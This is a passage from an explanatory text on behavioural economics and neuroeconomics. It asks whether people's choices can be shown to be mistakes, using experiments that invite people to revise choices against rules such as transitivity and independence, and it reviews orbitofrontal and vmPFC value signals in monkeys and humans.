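An observer who wants to know whether the cafeteria customer made a mistake could ask him. He took cake on one day and fruit on another, and he may be able to say which choice he would undo. Methods that infer errors from choices alone need an outsider to decide which choices to trust, and the customer seems better able to judge that than anyone else. But his answer may depend on how the question is worded, just as his choice of food depended on how it was displayed.

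### Two ways of asking about the same bet

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein ran three experiments in which people chose one bet from each of several pairs. One bet in each pair had a better chance of winning, and the other had a bigger prize. The same people later named a price for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other one.

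Suppose a woman can have a 90 percent chance of £4 or a 20 percent chance of £20, and she chooses the first. When someone asks what she would sell each bet for, she says £3.50 for the first and £5 for the second. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she prefers the second bet, which contradicts her choice.

Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that people process the same information differently in the two tasks. Someone who names a price starts from the prize and adjusts it downwards for the odds. If she doesn't adjust far enough, she overprices the bet with the big prize. Someone who chooses between two bets has no such starting point.

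Slovic and other psychologists later concluded more broadly that people often construct a preference when somebody asks for one, instead of recalling one they already have. Hayden and Niv use this idea to argue that the brain does not store values. On this view, the woman had no ranking of the two bets until she had to produce one, and the two questions led her to produce different rankings.

The reversals don't prove that conclusion, because she may have had a settled ranking all along and be bad at pricing bets. Presumably no way of asking would get her to prefer a 20 percent chance of £4 to a 90 percent chance of £4, either. The idea that people construct their preferences when asked is most plausible when they have to trade off unlike things, such as odds against prizes.

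### Savage changes his mind

If people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, they should want to change those choices when somebody shows them the problem. The statistician Leonard Savage changed his mind in this way about a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In the puzzle, people choose between lotteries A and B, then between lotteries C and D, each with a hundred tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
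|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Like many people, Savage first preferred A to B and D to C. Then he noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they give no reason to prefer either option in each pair. On the other eleven tickets, C is identical to A and D is identical to B. He switched from D to C and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". His rule, the sure-thing principle, is that outcomes two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. It is closely related to the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

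In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave participants problems of this kind, showed them arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. But the experiment had only 29 participants and the choices were hypothetical, so it is weak evidence.

### Larger experiments

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students saw some problems twice in different forms, for instance once as a lottery whose prizes were further lotteries and once as a single lottery with the same overall odds. When a student's answers differed, the researchers showed her both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. She could then change either answer, both or neither.

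Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. They gave inconsistent answers in 22.4 percent of the cases where they could have at the start, and in 8.4 percent by the end of the second session. The share of possible cycles in their choices fell even further, from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. But their choices also depended partly on outcomes that could no longer happen, and reconsidering did not make them more consistent about this.

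Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that reconsidering made people more or less cautious on average. They also invited people to revise answers that were already consistent. People changed only 1.9 percent of these, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they weren't changing answers just because they had the chance.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant picked black over grey and grey over white, the experimenters would pick black over white for her. She could accept this rule or keep the choice between black and white for herself.

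She decided on six rules in this way. Besides transitivity, they were:

- Consistency: make the same choice when the same options come up again.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you pick one lottery out of three, don't switch to another when the third is withdrawn.
- Dominance: never take a lottery when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize.
- Independence and branch independence: two relatives of Savage's principle.

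On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the reverse of each rule, such as picking white over black in the transitivity example. Only about 10 percent accepted the reversed rules, so participants were not agreeing to everything.

The participants then chose between real lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to get them to break the rules. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each accepted rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Of the 468 violations, participants resolved 47 percent by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13 percent by dropping the rule. In 37 percent they changed nothing and so still accepted a rule that their choices broke.

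One problem was a small version of Allais's puzzle. Participants chose between $10 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $13.50, and separately between a 25 percent chance of $10 and a 20 percent chance of $13.50. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so the independence rule requires the same choice in both. Nielsen and Rehbeck report in their appendix that 37 people who had accepted the rule broke it here. Eleven changed their choices to follow the rule, four dropped the rule, and 21 changed neither.

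### Which rules people return to

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced these results from the original data, then analyzed each rule separately and accounted for people who contributed several violations. People changed their choices to fit the real rule significantly more often than to fit its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Similarly, in Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up, which tested independence online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of violations, the same percentage as for its reverse.

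Bayle and colleagues also ran an online experiment on independence of irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. On average, people who had accepted the rule and broken it revised 21 percent of their violations to follow it, compared with 7 percent for the reverse rule. The difference is clear, but people left most violations unchanged. More worryingly, 51 percent of participants accepted the reverse rule, which requires switching away from their favourite lottery when a third one disappears. Hardly anyone can want that, so accepting a rule on a screen is weak evidence of wanting to follow it.

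Bayle and colleagues suggest that people recognise mistakes only when the rule is simple enough. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's dominance problems supports this:

- Lottery A: 10 percent chance of $2, 5 percent chance of $16, 85 percent chance of $19.
- Lottery B: 5 percent chance of $2, 5 percent chance of $3, 90 percent chance of $19.

Lottery B is lottery A with two improvements. Half of the chance of $2 becomes a chance of $3, and the chance of $16 becomes a chance of $19. But someone who compares the lotteries line by line sees $16 against $3 and may pick A. Of the 55 people who had accepted the dominance rule and still picked A, only 18 switched to B after seeing the conflict. Twelve dropped the rule, and 25 kept both the rule and their choice of A.

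The other 37 probably still hadn't seen that their lottery was worse, rather than really wanting the worse one. So when someone keeps a choice after an experimenter has explained the problem, she doesn't necessarily prefer it. Bayle and colleagues are less cautious about independence. They interpret people's refusal to revise their choices as a rejection of that rule, although their point about complexity would explain the refusal just as well.

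### Why another team found the opposite

Humphrey and Kruse repeated Slovic and Tversky's experiment with larger samples in two studies (2024 and 2025), and again many people stood by their choices after reading the arguments. They also criticized Nielsen and Rehbeck for looking only at people who first accepted a rule and then broke it. This would exclude someone who rejected a rule from the start, broke it and never regretted it, although she is the clearest case of a person who doesn't want to follow it.

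Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to address this complaint. Their main results cover four of the six rules and come from 237 people, mostly students, at a laboratory in Bonn. All participants could revise all their responses, whether or not they had accepted or broken a rule. If a participant broke a rule but ended up accepting it and choosing in line with it, the researchers called the violation a mistake. If she ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, they called the violation intentional.

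Each of the 237 people had four rules to keep or break, which makes 948 cases. In 59 percent of them the person never broke the rule, and another 16 percent were too unclear to classify. Of the remaining quarter, about 70 percent were intentional violations.

Herweg and colleagues made several other changes that could have pushed people towards rejecting the rules. They left out the reversed rules, because ordinary rules may look better beside silly ones. They called the rules "choice assistants" and showed people all their choices under a rule together. They also used lotteries in which avoiding regret gives people a reason to break the rules.

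For example, suppose one draw decides what three lotteries pay. They pay €24, €14 and €9 respectively with a 40 percent chance, €5, €14 and €9 with a 30 percent chance, and €5, €3 and €9 with a 30 percent chance. Someone who hates to miss a much bigger prize may take the second lottery over the first, because the first could pay her €5 when the second would have paid €14. For similar reasons, she may take the third over the second and the first over the third. Her choices form a cycle, but like Maurice, she can explain it by pointing to what she would have turned down.

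The next table shows, for both experiments, the share of clear cases in which people rejected the rule and kept their choices. The comparison is rough because the figures for Nielsen and Rehbeck count single violations.

| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues, people who first accepted the rule | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 42% | 13% | 45% |
| Transitivity | 7% | 43% | 73% |
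| Consistency | 0% | 45% | 75% |
| Branch independence | 0% | 63% | 91% |

Counting people who never accepted the rule raises the share by about 30 percentage points for every rule. That explains a good part of the disagreement, but a large gap remains for every rule except dominance, even among people who accepted the rule first.

Whether people see their transitivity violations as mistakes probably depends on which lotteries they are offered. Most of the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment came from questions that compared one lottery with a series of certain amounts. Someone who takes $14.50 over the lottery but then takes the lottery over $15 has made a mistake, and she will usually admit it. Someone who violates transitivity because she wants to avoid regret can give a reason for her choices.

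Regret can't fully explain the intentional violations, though. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the same lotteries without showing which prizes went together. Nobody in this group broke the dominance rule, perhaps because the better lottery was easy to spot. But for the other three rules, the share of intentional violations stayed between 71 and 87 percent. This is odd for consistency, because without the information about prizes, the test just asked the same question twice, and it is not obvious what anyone would intend by answering it differently.

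The classification may count too many people as intentional violators. A participant who leaves a rule unselected, breaks it and then changes nothing is counted as one, even if she is tired and has stopped reading. She may also never have rejected the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that, in their own version, someone who agrees with a rule but expects to follow it anyway has little reason to give up making the choices herself. In Herweg and colleagues' main experiment, people had changed their minds about the rule in only 29 percent of the intentional cases. In the rest, they had left it unselected from the beginning.

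Herweg and colleagues respond to the worry about tiredness by pointing out that people changed their minds about the rule in just 3 percent of the mistakes. But a violation counts as a mistake only if the person changed her lottery choices, so everyone in that group had made some effort to revise. The 70 percent therefore probably includes many people who had no firm view.

### Misunderstanding the options and failing to pick the best

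In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) look for a test that doesn't depend on people changing their minds. They call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, knew what the chooser cared about and could calculate perfectly would choose differently. This can happen in two main ways. In a characterisation failure, the chooser misunderstands her options or their consequences, like the woman who followed the sign that a prankster had turned. In an optimisation failure, she understands her options but doesn't pick the best one by her own standards.

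They also consider the possibility that someone has the wrong standards, and set it aside. If she understands everything and picks what she likes best, they see no evidence that could prove she should have liked something else.

Characterisation failures are fairly easy to detect, because an experimenter can ask people to describe their options. Bernheim and colleagues had participants fill in a table with the chance and the payment attached to each colour of ticket in a lottery. When people did this before choosing, they got 11 percent of the tables for risky choices wrong. Those who filled in the tables correctly chose a certain payment over a gamble 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the others. This is the opposite of what we would expect if misunderstanding caused people's caution about small gambles.

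Bernheim and colleagues used choices with a right answer to show that the tables miss some errors. Every ticket within an option paid the same amount, but participants had to do arithmetic to compare the options, such as $23 and 0.8 × $30. They picked the smaller amount 11 percent of the time, and in a quarter of those cases they had filled in the tables correctly. Some may have distrusted their arithmetic and chosen the amount that needed no calculation.

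To catch optimisation failures, Bernheim and colleagues tried two broader tests that other economists had proposed. One treats a choice as suspect if the person says she isn't confident in it. The other, called pattern matching, treats a pattern in risky choices as suspect if it also appears in riskless choices, where the pattern is plainly an error.

The two tests gave opposite results. People also leaned towards the certain payment in the riskless choices, so pattern matching implied that their caution about gambles was an error. The confidence test suggested instead that the less cautious choices were the mistakes, because people who lacked confidence in a choice involving risk had taken the safer option only 43 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the rest.

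Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 new participants why they had felt unsure. For half of the risky choices, a leading reason was that the option they had picked might not pay out, which people can worry about even with an excellent bet. Reasons that implied a poor decision, such as a careless shortcut, were the top reasons for only 22 percent. Pattern matching did no better, because the similarity mostly disappeared once people realised that the riskless choices involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that neither test is reliable, so there is still no good general way to detect the second kind of failure.

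### What a revised choice proves

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that a revised choice is a better guide to what a person wants because she knows more when she makes it. Benjamin and colleagues assume that it is closer to what she would choose after full deliberation and without reasoning errors. Both assumptions are sensible, but they are normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because a person's answer to a question is also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

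A more practical worry is that participants are trying to please the experimenter. The 1.9 percent revision rate for consistent answers doesn't rule this out, because participants who wanted to please would leave those answers alone too. Nielsen and Rehbeck's reversed rules are a better check. When people found that their choices broke a reversed rule, they dropped the rule more often than they changed their choices. But participants who wanted to please might also guess that economists don't want them to follow an unreasonable rule.

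Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants rank revising their choices under each rule against an extra dollar, and 46 percent ranked at least one rule above the dollar. Participants earned about $14 on average, so a dollar is a noticeable amount to give up just to be polite. Still, more than half preferred the dollar every time.

It is even harder to tell whether a revision corrects an old mistake or expresses a new preference. If people construct one ranking when they choose and another when they name a price, they may construct a third when they see two of their choices next to a rule. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online participants said that the choices they had switched back to fit the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". That sounds like someone who had no firm preference and used the rule to decide, in which case the first choice didn't go against any preference.

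A longer gap between sessions would help identify people who changed their choices only to be polite, since they might go back to their old choices when nobody prompted them. But it would not distinguish a corrected mistake from a new preference, because both could last.

The evidence that a choice was a mistake is strongest when the person already had the preference that leads her to revise it. The 18 people who switched to the better lottery in the dominance problem presumably wanted more money all along and had misread the numbers. In the same way, the woman who missed her train had a ticket before anyone asked her where she was going. Savage's case lacks such evidence of an earlier preference. He wanted the chance of $2,500,000 until he compared it with his other choice, and he corrected an error only if he already cared more about his principle than about the prize.

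## Neurons and brain regions whose activity follows value

The ticket in the woman's pocket shows that she wanted the train before anyone asked her, and her brain activity might show it too, if researchers knew where to look and how to interpret it. Neuroscientists have looked mostly in two overlapping regions at the front of the brain, the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), which lies above the eyes, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. In both regions, they have found activity that rises and falls with subjective value.

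In almost all of this research, researchers first use choices to estimate what each option is worth, then look for brain activity that matches the estimates. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that "subjective value" in this literature refers to what someone chooses, not to how pleasant it feels. The estimates rest on the same kinds of assumptions as any other inference from choice, so even a neuron whose activity matches them perfectly is matching an interpretation of the behaviour.

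### Water against Kool-Aid

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between two drinks. Coloured squares on a screen showed the offers, with the colour standing for the drink and the number of squares for the amount, and the monkey chose by looking left or right. In one session, the offers ranged from two drops of water against one of Kool-Aid to one drop of water against ten of Kool-Aid. When offered one drop of water or four of Kool-Aid, the monkey chose each about half the time, so a drop of water was worth about four drops of Kool-Aid to it in that session.

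Few offers land exactly on the point of indifference, so researchers fit a curve to all the choices in a session. Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa, in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, used this one for later experiments of the same type:

P(monkey chooses B) = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*q*_B/*q*_A)).

*q*_A and *q*_B are the amounts of the two drinks, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The exchange rate is exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁), the ratio of amounts at which the monkey is equally likely to choose either drink, and *a*₁ measures how sharply its choices switch around that ratio. Suppose the exchange rate is 4 and *a*₁ is 2. A monkey choosing between one drop of water and some Kool-Aid would take the Kool-Aid 8 percent of the time if offered two drops of it, half the time if offered four, and 79 percent of the time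 if offered six. The formula closely resembles the noise models that economists use, and it needs the same assumption that the chooser picks the better option more often than the worse one.

The researchers can use the exchange rate to predict how a neuron would respond if its activity followed a particular kind of value. The next table gives these predictions for a few offers, with value measured in drops of Kool-Aid.

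| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the water | Value of the Kool-Aid | Value chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 water or 1 Kool-Aid | Water | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 water or 2 Kool-Aid | Water | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 water or 4 Kool-Aid | Either | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 water or 10 Kool-Aid | Kool-Aid | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad compared the neurons' activity with these quantities and with many others, including the sum of the two offers' values and the difference between them. Three variables explained the activity best, according to *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011). Offer value cells follow the value of one drink, whichever drink the monkey chooses, so each matches either the third or the fourth column. Chosen value cells match the last column. Chosen juice cells have one level of activity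 when the monkey picks water and another when it picks Kool-Aid, regardless of the amounts. All three types are common. Shi and colleagues worked with 183 offer value cells, 174 chosen value cells and 160 chosen juice cells.

One chosen value cell responds about equally when the monkey picks one drop of water and when it picks four drops of Kool-Aid. A cell that followed the amount of liquid would respond very differently to the two, and one that followed the taste of water wouldn't respond to the Kool-Aid at all. These amounts of the two drinks have little in common except that the monkey is willing to swap one for the other.

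These signals also do not depend on where the drink appears or which way the monkey has to look to get it. If the woman's brain works the same way, its signals follow the value of catching the train, not of turning left at the corner. This is roughly what a preference about the world should look like, although a monkey's liking for juice is a very simple example.

The findings in rodents are less clear-cut. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that different cells in the rodent OFC respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, and that the activity of many cells depends on spatial location. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* later described the same three groups of cells in mice as in monkeys. This is the closest rodent match to the monkey work so far, but these signals also depended on location.

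### What changes the signal and what does not

Later experiments went beyond juice type and amount, varying the probability of getting the juice, the delay and the physical effort. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe OFC activity that combined these factors, giving each the weight implied by the animals' choices. In one experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC neurons followed the combined value of the juice and the picture, estimated from how much juice the monkeys would give up.

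In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) tested whether the signal for one juice depends on the alternative. They found that a cell that followed the value of apple juice behaved the same whether the other drink was grape juice or water. This resembles the menu independence that Kőszegi and Rabin say economists assume too readily. It would also explain why people seldom make circular choices. If home, Rome and mountaineering each have the same value whatever else is on offer, Maurice cannot prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. But people do make circular choices under carefully designed conditions, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai leave open how far the independence extends. Even where it holds, it only shows that this signal does not depend on the menu. A guest's reluctance to take the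 last big apple may be represented elsewhere.

The scale of the signal is less stable, because OFC neurons adapt to the range of values on offer. A neuron has a limited range of firing rates, which has to cover choices between ice creams as well as choices between cars. Suppose a cell fires between 5 and 25 times a second, and the offers in one block of trials are worth between 0 and 4 drops. Then 15 spikes a second stand for 2 drops. If the offers in the next block go up to 10 drops, the cell gradually spreads the same firing rates over the wider range, and 15 spikes a second come to stand for 5 drops. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai say the full adjustment seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

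Neurons linked to one juice can also become linked to another when the juices on offer change, as Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016) found in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*. So no single cell can be identified as the monkey's preference for apple juice. To read the value of apple juice from these neurons, an observer has to know both how fast each cell is firing and what else has been available recently.

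### Testing neurons against indifference curves

Wolfram Schultz's group at Cambridge gave OFC neurons a harder test, taken from the economics of revealed preference. Each offer in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves* (2019) was a bundle of two drinks, like the shopper's coffee and cake, instead of the single drink used in the 2006 experiment. The group kept one bundle fixed and varied the other until the monkey chose each equally often. Joining the bundles that the monkey liked equally gives an indifference curve, and the monkey prefers any bundle on a higher curve to any bundle on a lower one. The group drew 30 curves from 545 points of indifference.

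A neuron that follows the monkey's ranking should respond equally to every bundle on the same indifference curve and differently to bundles on different curves. One cell responded almost the same to two bundles on the same curve, although the second had 0.3 ml less blackcurrant juice and 0.15 ml more grape juice than the first. It responded more strongly to a third bundle, on a higher curve, that had less blackcurrant than the first and less grape than the second. A cell that tracked only blackcurrant should have responded less to the third bundle than to the first, and a cell that tracked only grape should have responded less to it than to the second.

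The researchers recorded from 694 neurons. Of the 391 that responded during choices between two real bundles, 152 (39 percent) passed the test. Another 57 (15 percent) responded to both juices but failed because their activity changed along a curve as well as between curves. A further 223 neurons followed the amount of only one juice, but together they did almost as well as the neurons that passed. Their combined activity produced curves close to those from the monkeys' choices. A population of neurons could therefore rank bundles even if few individual neurons followed the ranking.

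Finding no significant difference between responses along a curve doesn't show that they are equal, since a small difference could be missed. The group therefore also trained a computer program to use the neurons' responses to tell bundles apart. It was right more than 80 percent of the time for bundles on different curves, but did no better than chance for bundles on the same curve. This makes it much less likely that the neurons were too noisy to show a difference.

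The curves were estimated from the monkey's choices, so they were valid only while its preferences stayed the same. Late in a session, a monkey would tire of one juice faster than the other, which changed the rate at which it would trade one for the other. The researchers discarded trials from 163 of the 694 neurons for this reason. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) studied this effect directly in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*. As the monkeys drank, their choices shifted against the juice they were tiring of, and the OFC signals followed the loss of value. The signals changed even though the contents of the bundle stayed the same, so they were not following the contents alone.

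### Electrodes in people

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked 20 such patients to bid up to 200 New Taiwan dollars (a little under seven US dollars) for snacks while the electrodes recorded their brain activity.

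The bids came from a type of auction in which participants do best by bidding exactly what an item is worth to them. The participant names the most she would pay for a snack, and then a price comes up at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys the snack at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. Suppose the snack is worth 60 dollars to her. If she bids 40 and the price is 50, she misses a snack she would have been glad to buy. If she bids 80 and the price is 70, she pays more than it is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she should bid exactly 60. She also has to understand this, and people don't always understand even simpler tasks.

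Shih and colleagues recorded from 166 electrode contacts in the OFC and from others in the hippocampus and insula. At about 30 percent of the sites, fast electrical activity followed the value of the snack on the screen. These sites were scattered among others that showed no such relationship. Each contact picks up the combined activity of many nearby cells, so the result does not show that people have the same three cell types as monkeys. *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons* (2025) reports recordings from single neurons in people choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later.

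The patients also bid more for a snack if they had bid highly on the one before, although the snacks appeared in random order. Ten of the 20 patients showed this effect clearly, and 25 of 35 healthy volunteers showed the same tendency. Activity at some OFC contacts tracked the value of the previous snack, and most of these contacts were different from those that tracked the value of the current one. A bid therefore depends slightly on the previous snack as well as the current one, and so does any value signal that researchers identify by matching brain activity to bids.

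### Bids for food in a scanner

Most evidence about people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain* describes a typical experiment, in which participants lie in the scanner, look at pictures of food and report what each is worth to them, often through the same kind of auction. Hilke Plassmann, John O'Doherty and Antonio Rangel did this with hungry volunteers in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions* (2007). Activity in the middle part of the OFC, where it overlaps the vmPFC, rose with the amount people were willing to pay. The relationship was weaker on trials where the experimenters told them what to bid. Since people saw the same sort of pictures and entered bids on both kinds of trial, this suggests that the activity had something to do with deciding what the food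 was worth.

An fMRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind changes in the activity of nearby cells. Each voxel, the smallest unit in the image, covers a block of tissue usually two or three millimetres across and contains at least many thousands of neurons. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* points out that the measurements are also too slow to follow the firing of single cells.

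Averaging over so many cells hides differences between them. Of the 152 neurons that passed the Cambridge group's test, 107 became more active as the bundles improved and 45 became less active, so their changes would partly cancel in an average. A scanner also can't separate cells that follow the offers from cells that follow the choice when both kinds are in the same voxel. If a voxel in the vmPFC becomes more active as bids go up, the people in the scanner may be valuing the food, registering what they have just decided, or both.

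Value signals tend to appear nearer the midline in human brain scans than in electrode recordings from monkeys, and the two areas have rather different connections. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest several possible reasons. Human and monkey brains may not correspond exactly, the monkeys have had long training, and scanner images of the central OFC are often weak or distorted. Activity near the midline may also reflect bodily responses such as a faster heartbeat, which are hard to separate from value. Some researchers also use "OFC" and "vmPFC" for the same area, which adds to the confusion.

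Still, the general finding is very reliable. Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined more than 200 imaging studies in a 2013 meta-analysis. As *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* summarises it, activity rose with subjective value most consistently in the vmPFC and in part of the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives many dopamine signals. Bartra and his colleagues also found regions, including part of the insula, that responded to both gains and losses. Activity in those regions may track how important an outcome is, whether good or bad. Activity in the vmPFC distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, which is the minimum one would expect of a preference signal.

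In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (2021), Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, also from the Cambridge group, estimated people's indifference curves for mixtures of two milkshakes and then scanned their brains. Signals in the striatum, the midbrain and the middle part of the OFC matched the curves.

### A common currency

People have to choose between things with no obvious common unit, such as an evening out and a new coat. In *The Root of All Value* (2012), Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued for the common-currency hypothesis, the idea that the brain does this by putting unlike goods on one numerical scale, and that part of the vmPFC represents that scale.

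Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list brain-scanning experiments on several kinds of choice, all of which found value signals in the middle or central orbitofrontal cortex (OFC). In some, people traded money against food, other consumer goods, risk or delay, and in one they weighed the chance of pain against the number of electric shocks. Another had people make hypothetical moral choices that set the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. The rescue experiment matters most for preference utilitarians, because its participants were judging outcomes from which they would gain nothing themselves.

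However, activity in the same voxels does not show that the same neurons are involved, because a voxel could contain one set of neurons for food and another for money. To show that the brain values both on a common scale, researchers also need to find that a snack and a sum of money produce equal activity when a person is indifferent between them. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad did a similar test with drinks, recording from single neurons.

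A person can choose consistently without a single scale of value in her head, for example by following a simple rule such as dividing her points equally. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, describe a single scale as mathematically necessary for consistent choices, which is too strong if it means a scale in the head. That the brain uses such a scale is a hypothesis that needs support from brain data.

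Stott and Redish think the brain data are evidence against a single central scale, because value signals appear in too many places. These include regions that control movement and even the primary visual cortex, where the response to the same sight can change when the target is more valuable. Some of these signals probably serve other purposes, such as directing attention to things that matter. Others may belong to separate systems that can each make decisions in their own way. Experiments with rats and monkeys found that value signals arise earlier in the ventral striatum than in the OFC or vmPFC.

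This leaves several candidates for where preferences are located in the brain. Stott and Redish ask what happens if these signals conflict. If one ranked the café above the doughnut shop and another ranked them the other way round, an observer would have to know which signal counted as Alice's preference, and measuring both more accurately would not answer that.

### Predicting choices before people make them

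A signal that appears while someone is choosing could be a result of the choice. There is stronger evidence that it reflects value if it appears before the choice, especially if the person doesn't yet know that she will have to choose.

In recordings from monkeys, the time between the neural activity and the choice it predicts is usually short. The program that the Cambridge group trained on OFC neurons could predict which of two bundles a monkey would take from activity just after the bundles appeared, with more than 80 percent accuracy when one was on a higher indifference curve. In another experiment, monkeys could drink their juice or save it and earn interest. A group of neurons in the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, predicted which they would do with an average accuracy of 78 percent, before the monkeys had learned what movement the choice would require. But monkeys usually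 take the better bundle, so an observer who knew only the indifference curves would also predict most choices. Cases where the offers are the same and the choice varies are more revealing. Padoa-Schioppa (2013), in *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions*, found that in these cases OFC activity was related to which option the monkey chose.

Ifat Levy and colleagues tested a longer gap between scanning and choice in *Choice from Non-Choice* (2011). Their participants lay in a scanner and looked at consumer goods one at a time, without having to make any decisions. Later, outside the scanner, they chose between pairs of the same goods. Activity during the earlier viewing, in parts of the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex that the researchers had selected in advance, predicted these choices better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The margin was modest, and asking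 people which good they would take is a better way to find out.

*Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014) tested a method for cases in which choices are missing or unreliable. Alec Smith and Colin Camerer wrote it with Bernheim and Rangel, whose own criterion for welfare relies on choices alone. People in a scanner looked at foods without choosing, and the researchers fitted a statistical model linking their brain responses to choices they made later. They then used the model to predict choices involving foods or people left out of the fitting. These predictions also beat chance, though they were far from perfect. The results for new people suggest that the relationship between brain activity and choice is at least partly similar across people.

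Both results bear on the theory that people construct a preference only when asked for one. If no part of the ranking existed beforehand, brain activity during passive viewing should not predict later choices. Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that a hungry person who looks at a picture of a cake for several seconds may start evaluating it without being told to, so she could have constructed her preference in the scanner. There are also less interesting possible explanations. For example, an eye-catching picture might both increase activity and make people more likely to choose the item.

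Recordings from single neurons offer some support for the idea that the brain signals value even when no choice is being made. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) had two macaques rank three gambles, then looked for a mixture of the best and worst gambles that each monkey liked as much as the middle one. On separate trials that required no choice, amygdala neurons responded to the size and probability of the reward in a way that matched each monkey's own preferences. Their responses to the mixture and the middle gamble were equal when the monkey had been indifferent between the two.

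Interpreting the brain data in these studies still depends on behaviour. Smith and his colleagues needed choices to fit their model. Levy's group did not need choices from the people in the scanner, but their only reason to expect that more activity would mean a stronger preference was that earlier experiments had compared activity with choices. An observer who believed that people always choose what they like least would predict the same choices from the same scans, but would call the vmPFC signal a measure of dislike.

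### When choices contradict each other

Value signals might help explain inconsistent choices as well as consistent ones. In *The Neural Computation of Inconsistent Choice Behavior* (2019), Kurtz-David and colleagues scanned 33 people and gave each about 108 budget lines like those in the Dutch experiment. For example, a participant might divide her tokens to get an even chance of 10 or 35 tokens, or of 45 or 10. Each token was worth five shekels. The researchers tested the choices against GARP and then calculated how much each choice conflicted with the rest.

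Parts of the medial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex were more active when a choice conflicted more with the other choices. Activity in some of the same medial prefrontal area also followed the value of what people chose. Kurtz-David and colleagues suggest that much inconsistency comes from random variation in the brain's calculation of value.

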